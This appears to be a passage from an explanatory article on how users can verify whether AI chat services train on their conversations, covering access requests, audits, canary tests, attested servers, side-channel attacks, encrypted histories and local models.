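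A formal access request, where the law gives users that right, is more effective because the company has to answer in writing and risks a fine if the answer is false. The most useful record to request is the dated log of changes to the training setting, if the company keeps one. European users can also ask when employees opened their data and why. In a 2023 case about a Finnish bank, the EU Court of Justice ruled that people are entitled to the dates and purposes of such access, though not usually to the employees' names. OpenAI's *Data usage for consumer services FAQ* says the company logs all access to user content, so those records should exist.

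An access request is unlikely to return copies of chats that OpenAI has separated from the user's account. OpenAI promises in its *EU privacy policy* not to re-identify such data, which also gives it a reason not to search its training data for one person's chats.

### Policy records and audits

Projects such as Open Terms Archive save copies of companies' terms and compare the versions. When Anthropic turned training on by default in August 2025, Wheeler also recorded that the company had added device location to the data it collects automatically, a change most headlines missed. ConductAtlas' *User Control Over Model Training Opt-Out* contains OpenAI's statement, as captured on 10 March 2026, that users "can easily choose" whether their content trains its models. ConductAtlas separates the policy's words from its own commentary, and only the policy's words are worth relying on.

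These records matter when a company edits a promise and later denies having made it. A complaint to the Federal Trade Commission needs this evidence because the agency has to compare what the company promised with what it did. But a tracker records only text, and only from the documents it follows. One that followed OpenAI's privacy policy but not its help pages could have missed the rule on rated conversations.

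Audits examine systems as well as written policies. OpenAI's *Security & privacy* page refers to testing by a team of security experts, which checks defenses against intruders. The usual audit for an online service is SOC 2, in which an accounting firm tests whether a company's security controls worked over a period of months. The company chooses which products and topics the firm examines. In 2025 OpenAI's SOC 2 report covered its business products and API, but not personal ChatGPT accounts. Full reports normally go only to customers who agree to keep them confidential.

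An auditor can also miss a serious privacy failure. A 2012 settlement with the FTC required Facebook to hire outside assessors, and in 2017 the accounting firm PwC reported that the company's privacy controls were working effectively. During the two years PwC assessed, Facebook had learned that data on millions of its users had gone to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy.

An auditor with access to OpenAI's systems could test whether ChatGPT's training opt-out works. The auditor could pick 3,000 opted-out accounts at random and look for their chats in the training set before the company removes the links between chats and accounts. If none appeared, the auditor could be about 95% confident that the opt-out fails for fewer than one account in 1,000. No such test is public.

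### Reports that the switch had turned itself back on

In September 2026, a group of users disputed whether ChatGPT's training setting stays off once someone turns it off, which is something people can check for themselves. The original thread, a "Tell HN" post on the technology forum Hacker News, drew comments on 9 and 10 September. The AI Downside's blog post *ChatGPT Trains on Your Chats by Default* (2026) describes the complaint. The person who started the thread had turned the setting off, "made a careful note of when I did it", and later found it on again.

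Other users also reported finding the switch back on. One had turned it off the week before and "checked this morning and voila, it was on". Another found it on after resubscribing and updating the app. But several people, notably in the EU, wrote that theirs had stayed off for months or years.

According to The AI Downside, an OpenAI employee replied in the thread that the company is extremely careful with users' privacy and does more than the law requires. The employee did not explain the reports.

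A separate argument on X, which began on 9 September, added to the confusion. The developer Edoardo Contente objected that OpenAI has two ways to opt out, the switch in the app and the request on its privacy website, which suggested that using one might not be enough. Thomas Sottiaux of OpenAI called this "flatly false". OpenAI's documentation by then said that either option is enough, so Sottiaux was right on that point, but he did not address whether the switch stays off.

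Neither side could prove its case in public. The users had their memories and, in one case, a note, which is better evidence but which nobody else could check against the account. OpenAI presumably has the records. It could not properly publish individual users' settings, but it could have published totals and did not. One example is the number of accounts whose setting changed from off to on in August without a request from the user's device.

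Several explanations would produce the same complaints:

- A software fault could reset the switch when a subscription lapses or an app updates.
- Some users may have looked at a different account, or at the separate switch for people who are signed out.
- Some may have misremembered, or pressed "Done" too late for the change to save.
- OpenAI could have reset the switch on purpose.

A deliberate reset is the least likely explanation. It would break a written promise, many employees would have to know about it, and OpenAI would gain little because few people opt out. A fault best explains the report about resubscribing. The regional difference is weak evidence either way, since OpenAI may handle European accounts more carefully, or a few Europeans may just have happened to reply. People whose setting has never reset have little reason to join such a thread, so we can't judge how common the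 problem is from the number of complaints.

Turning the switch off again does not fully fix the problem for an affected user, because OpenAI's promise covers only new conversations. Someone who finds it on should take a screenshot, turn it off, and consider deleting any sensitive chats from the weeks in between. Filing the request on the privacy website as well creates a separate record of the choice.

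OpenAI's *Advanced Account Security* describes a stronger option for people at high risk of hacking. It automatically excludes an account's conversations from training, so the user has no separate preference to check. But sign-in sessions are shorter, and OpenAI's support staff can't help users who lose their keys get back in.

### The mathematicians who asked OpenAI

Even a well-placed user who asks the company directly may not find out whether it trained on their chats. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematics professor at New York University, worked for almost a year with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, on a problem about fluid motion. They put all their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question closely related to their work.

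Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes Buckmaster, who says he asked OpenAI whether the model had been trained on his and his collaborator's sessions or had access to them. OpenAI replied that it did not look up user data. He asked again about training and got no answer. OpenAI later stated that its researchers and agents had not seen the pair's work before its release, but that it "cannot rule out" that de-identified data from their use of its products had helped improve its models. It called this unlikely and noted that the proofs differ significantly. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, also reports that the company denied any ties to other research.

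Buckmaster accused nobody, writing, "I do not know whether our data was used." *Your data never left your computer* (2026), a blog essay that quotes his statement, notes that OpenAI's answer was the only evidence he had. *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026) agrees that nothing proves the pair's drafts were used to train the model, and argues that outsiders have no good way to audit where a closed model's ideas came from.

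The dispute is not evidence that the training setting fails. If the setting works, and both men had opted out for the whole year and never rated a reply, OpenAI could have ruled the possibility out. OpenAI may have hedged because one of them had training on for some of that time, because it chose not to look into their accounts, or because it can't easily trace de-identified chats back to the two men.

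### Planting a number

Some users try to test whether a company trains on their chats by putting random text in a chat, waiting for a new model, and checking whether the model has learned the text. Researchers call the planted text a canary. *The Secret Sharer* (Carlini et al., 2019) turned the idea into a measurement called exposure.

Suppose the user types "The number on my file is 418730296" in a single chat. There are a billion possible nine-digit numbers, counting those that start with zero. When a new model comes out, the tester works out how probable it finds the sentence with each of the billion numbers in turn, and ranks them from most to least probable. Then

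exposure = log₂|R| − log₂(rank)

R is the set of candidates, |R| is its size (10⁹), and the rank is the planted number's place in the list. If the planted number comes first, its exposure is log₂(10⁹) − log₂(1), or about 29.9 bits, which is the maximum. Its exposure is 19.9 bits in 1,000th place and 1 bit halfway down the list.

A number that was not in the training data is equally likely to rank anywhere in the list, so it scores about 1.4 bits on average. It scores 10 bits or more by chance about once in 1,000 attempts. A score of 25 bits would therefore be very strong evidence that the model was trained on the number.

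An ordinary user can't calculate the score, because ChatGPT displays a reply and not the billion probabilities the calculation needs. The user can only ask the model to finish the sentence, which works only if the number is near the top of the list. Some developer interfaces show the probabilities of the 20 or so most likely next tokens, but a model may split the number into three tokens with 1,000 possibilities each. If training left only a faint trace of the number, the right token would rank well outside the top 20.

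The trace a random number leaves in the model is also likely to be faint. In the experiment by Banaei and colleagues, training on a document once made each of its tokens about 2% more probable. If each of the number's three tokens gained 2%, the whole number would become about 6% more probable, rising from 1 to 1.06 in a billion. A random number may leave a stronger trace than an ordinary document because the model predicts it so badly, but repetition still matters a lot. Carlini and colleagues planted phrases in the training data for Smart Compose, Gmail's sentence-completion feature. A phrase inserted 10,000 times reached an exposure of only about 10 bits.

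A failure to find the number proves nothing, because there are many ways to train on a chat without leaving the number behind:

- The company's filter may have removed it. Nine digits look like a US social security number, and OpenAI's filter is designed to strip out account numbers.
- The company may have trained the model to predict its own replies and not the user's text, or used the chat only to judge which replies people like.
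- The chat may be waiting for a later model.
- The model may know the number but have learned not to repeat private data. Willison once asked someone at OpenAI whether a secret key that slipped into his Codex session could come out in a stranger's. He was assured that the company takes great pains to prevent this, but not told how.

A filter is less likely to catch a string of four words picked at random from a list of 7,776. Such a string has a maximum exposure of about 51.7 bits. Choosing the words this way addresses only the filtering problem. In September 2026, one person reported in an online discussion that they had planted hundreds of strings in chats with all the big providers and had rarely found one again. Not finding a string could mean that the company doesn't train on the chats or that its training leaves no visible trace.

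A positive result can also mislead, because ChatGPT's memory could carry the number from the old chat into the new one. The user should test from a different account with web search off, and should never have posted the number anywhere else. If the model still completes all nine digits, chance is a very unlikely explanation. The user would then know that the chat had been used for training or had leaked, but without a screenshot of the setting, they would not know whether it was off at the time of the chat.

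The test would work much better with a comparison group. A regulator could have a company plant numbers in thousands of accounts, half with training on and half with it off, and measure their exposure using internal access to the model. If the numbers from the first half scored highly and the others scored at about chance level, the setting would have passed the test. An outsider who plants numbers only in accounts with training off can't tell whether the test could have detected training on them.

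### Servers that prove what they are running

A service can instead be designed so that the user's device can check the server before sending anything. This depends on **remote attestation**, a cryptographic proof of which software the server is running. To produce the proof, a special chip in the server calculates a fingerprint of the software, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one line, and signs it with a key that never leaves the chip.

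Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in June 2024, is the best-documented example. It handles requests to Apple's AI features that are too demanding for an iPhone. In outline, it works like this:

1. Apple writes the server software and publishes its fingerprint in a public log. The log only allows additions, so Apple can't quietly remove an entry.
2. When a server starts, its chip checks the software and creates a pair of keys. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt a message, but only that server can decrypt it.
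3. The chip signs a statement that the public key belongs to a genuine Apple server running software with a particular fingerprint.
4. The iPhone checks the signature and looks for the fingerprint in the log. If either check fails, it refuses to send the request.
5. The iPhone encrypts the request so that only the servers it has checked can read it. The request travels through a relay run by another company, which hides the user's internet address from Apple.
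6. The server answers and discards the request. It also throws away its storage key each time it restarts, so anything left on the disk becomes unreadable.

If Apple's server software has no way to save a request, there is nothing to train on, so users don't need a training setting. An iPhone connects only to software whose fingerprint Apple has published, so Apple would have to publish the fingerprint of any altered version before iPhones would use it. Apple also can't easily single out one person, because it would have to publish the special version for everyone to see.

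The fingerprint identifies the software, but someone has to examine the software to establish that it handles data as promised. Apple promised to publish the software for every version within 90 days, gave researchers a way to run it on a Mac, and offered up to $1 million for reports of the most serious flaws. Users still have to trust that Apple designed the chip honestly, that the iPhone performs the checks, and that enough experts are examining the software, since few users could do so themselves.

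Meta described a similar system for WhatsApp, Private Processing, in April 2025. WhatsApp messages are end-to-end encrypted, so only the people in the conversation hold the keys and Meta's ordinary servers can't summarise them. If a user asks for a summary of unread messages, the phone checks a sealed server's attestation, compares the server's fingerprint with a log kept by another company, and sends the messages encrypted so that only that server can read them. The servers use AMD processors and Nvidia graphics chips that hide a program's memory from whoever runs the machine.

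The security firm Trail of Bits audited that system before its launch and found ways around the guarantee. Some configuration data loaded after the chip had taken its fingerprint, so an insider could have added code without changing the fingerprint. An attacker might also have reused an old attestation, because the design did not prove that each one was fresh. Meta fixed the problems. The audit is a good argument for outside inspection, since Meta would have described the system the same way in its marketing with or without the flaws.

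Google announced Private AI Compute in November 2025 for features on its Pixel phones, such as summaries of voice recordings. The phone checks a server's attestation and sets up an encrypted connection with it. That server then passes the request to other servers that have proved their identity to it. The models run on Google's own chips. NCC Group, a security firm that Google hired, found a timing weakness that might unmask a user under some conditions. Google considered the risk low because many people use the system at once. NCC Group judged that Google had tightly limited the exposure of user data unless the company as a whole decided otherwise. At launch, Google offered outside researchers nothing as complete as Apple's package.

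At launch, none of these systems covered the ordinary ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini apps. Private Processing protected WhatsApp summaries and writing suggestions but not direct chats with Meta AI. When Siri passes a question to ChatGPT, the question leaves Private Cloud Compute, and OpenAI's terms apply if the user has linked a ChatGPT account. A user therefore can't rely on the brand name and has to find out which system handles a particular feature.

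### Attacks on sealed servers and what they cost

Attestation is reliable only if the keys inside the chips stay secret. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack that uses less than $1,000 of equipment to watch the traffic between a processor and its memory. They extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD machines, including keys that Intel machines use to sign attestations. With such a key, an attacker could make an ordinary computer pass for a sealed one and read everything sent to it.

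The attacker needs physical access to the server. That rules out most hackers, but not the company that owns the data centre, which the system is supposed to guard against. Intel's and AMD's designs are not meant to stop physical attacks of this kind. Companies can add cameras, locked racks and outside observers, but users then have to rely on people and procedures again. The researchers did not test Apple's chips.

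An eavesdropper may also learn the topic of a conversation without breaking the encryption. Chat services send a reply in pieces, and an eavesdropper can see the size and timing of each piece. In November 2025 Microsoft researchers showed with an attack called Whisper Leak that software could often use this information to recognise that an encrypted conversation was about money laundering. OpenAI, Microsoft and others responded by adding random padding to the replies.

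A service that keeps no data is also less useful. It can't recall a diagnosis from an earlier chat unless the phone stores it and sends it again. Engineers have less information when something breaks. The company can also no longer see slow attacks spread over many requests, the problem Anthropic's 30-day storage rule is meant to address.

### Encrypted histories

Some smaller services encrypt saved chats so that the company can't read them. Lumo, which the Swiss company Proton launched in July 2025, locks each saved conversation with keys that only the user's devices can open. A hacker or a police force that copied Proton's storage would get scrambled text. Any copy left on the servers after a user deletes a chat would also be unreadable without the key.

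Proton's encrypted storage gives users much less assurance about training. A model can't answer a message it can't read, so the message is briefly readable on Proton's servers before the encrypted copy is stored. Users have to trust Proton not to keep the readable version. In late 2025, Moxie Marlinspike, the creator of the messaging app Signal, introduced a service called Confer that closes this gap by combining encrypted histories with attested servers.

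Both kinds of service depend on their encryption code. If that code runs on a web page, the company sends it again on each visit and could, in principle, send one user an altered version. Publishing the code helps only if someone checks that users receive the published version. Users who lose their keys can also lose their history. These services mainly use models that anyone can download, because the makers of the strongest closed models don't let others host them.

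### Models on the user's own device

A person who runs a model on their own computer can turn off the internet connection and ask it a question. If the model still answers, it is running on the device. This check isn't possible with an online service.

A downloaded model is a file of numbers and can't send anything by itself, but the app that runs it can. The app could save conversations while the computer is offline and upload them once it reconnects. A cautious user can block the app with a firewall, which takes a few minutes, or keep the computer offline. Some apps offer both local and remote models. In September 2025, Ollama, a popular program for running models at home, added models that run on its own servers, and they appear alongside the local ones.

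A computer's memory limits how capable a model it can run locally. Models usually store each parameter in 16 bits, but home users often reduce this to 4, with some loss of quality. At 4 bits, a model with eight billion parameters needs about 4 GB, which fits in an ordinary laptop's memory. One with a trillion parameters needs about 500 GB, far more than almost any home computer has. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released for download in August 2025, needs about 16 GB.

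A local model of that size can explain what sarcoidosis is and help draft questions for a doctor, but it will make more mistakes than the best online models, and mistakes matter on a medical question. It also lacks recent information unless it searches the web, in which case the search engine receives the query. One compromise is to ask the large online model the general question, without personal details, and give the hospital letter only to the local one.

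With a local model, conversations stay on the user's computer, usually in an unencrypted file. Many of the chat logs that have reached American courts came from users' own devices, so someone who switches to a local model for privacy should still encrypt the disk and delete old chats.
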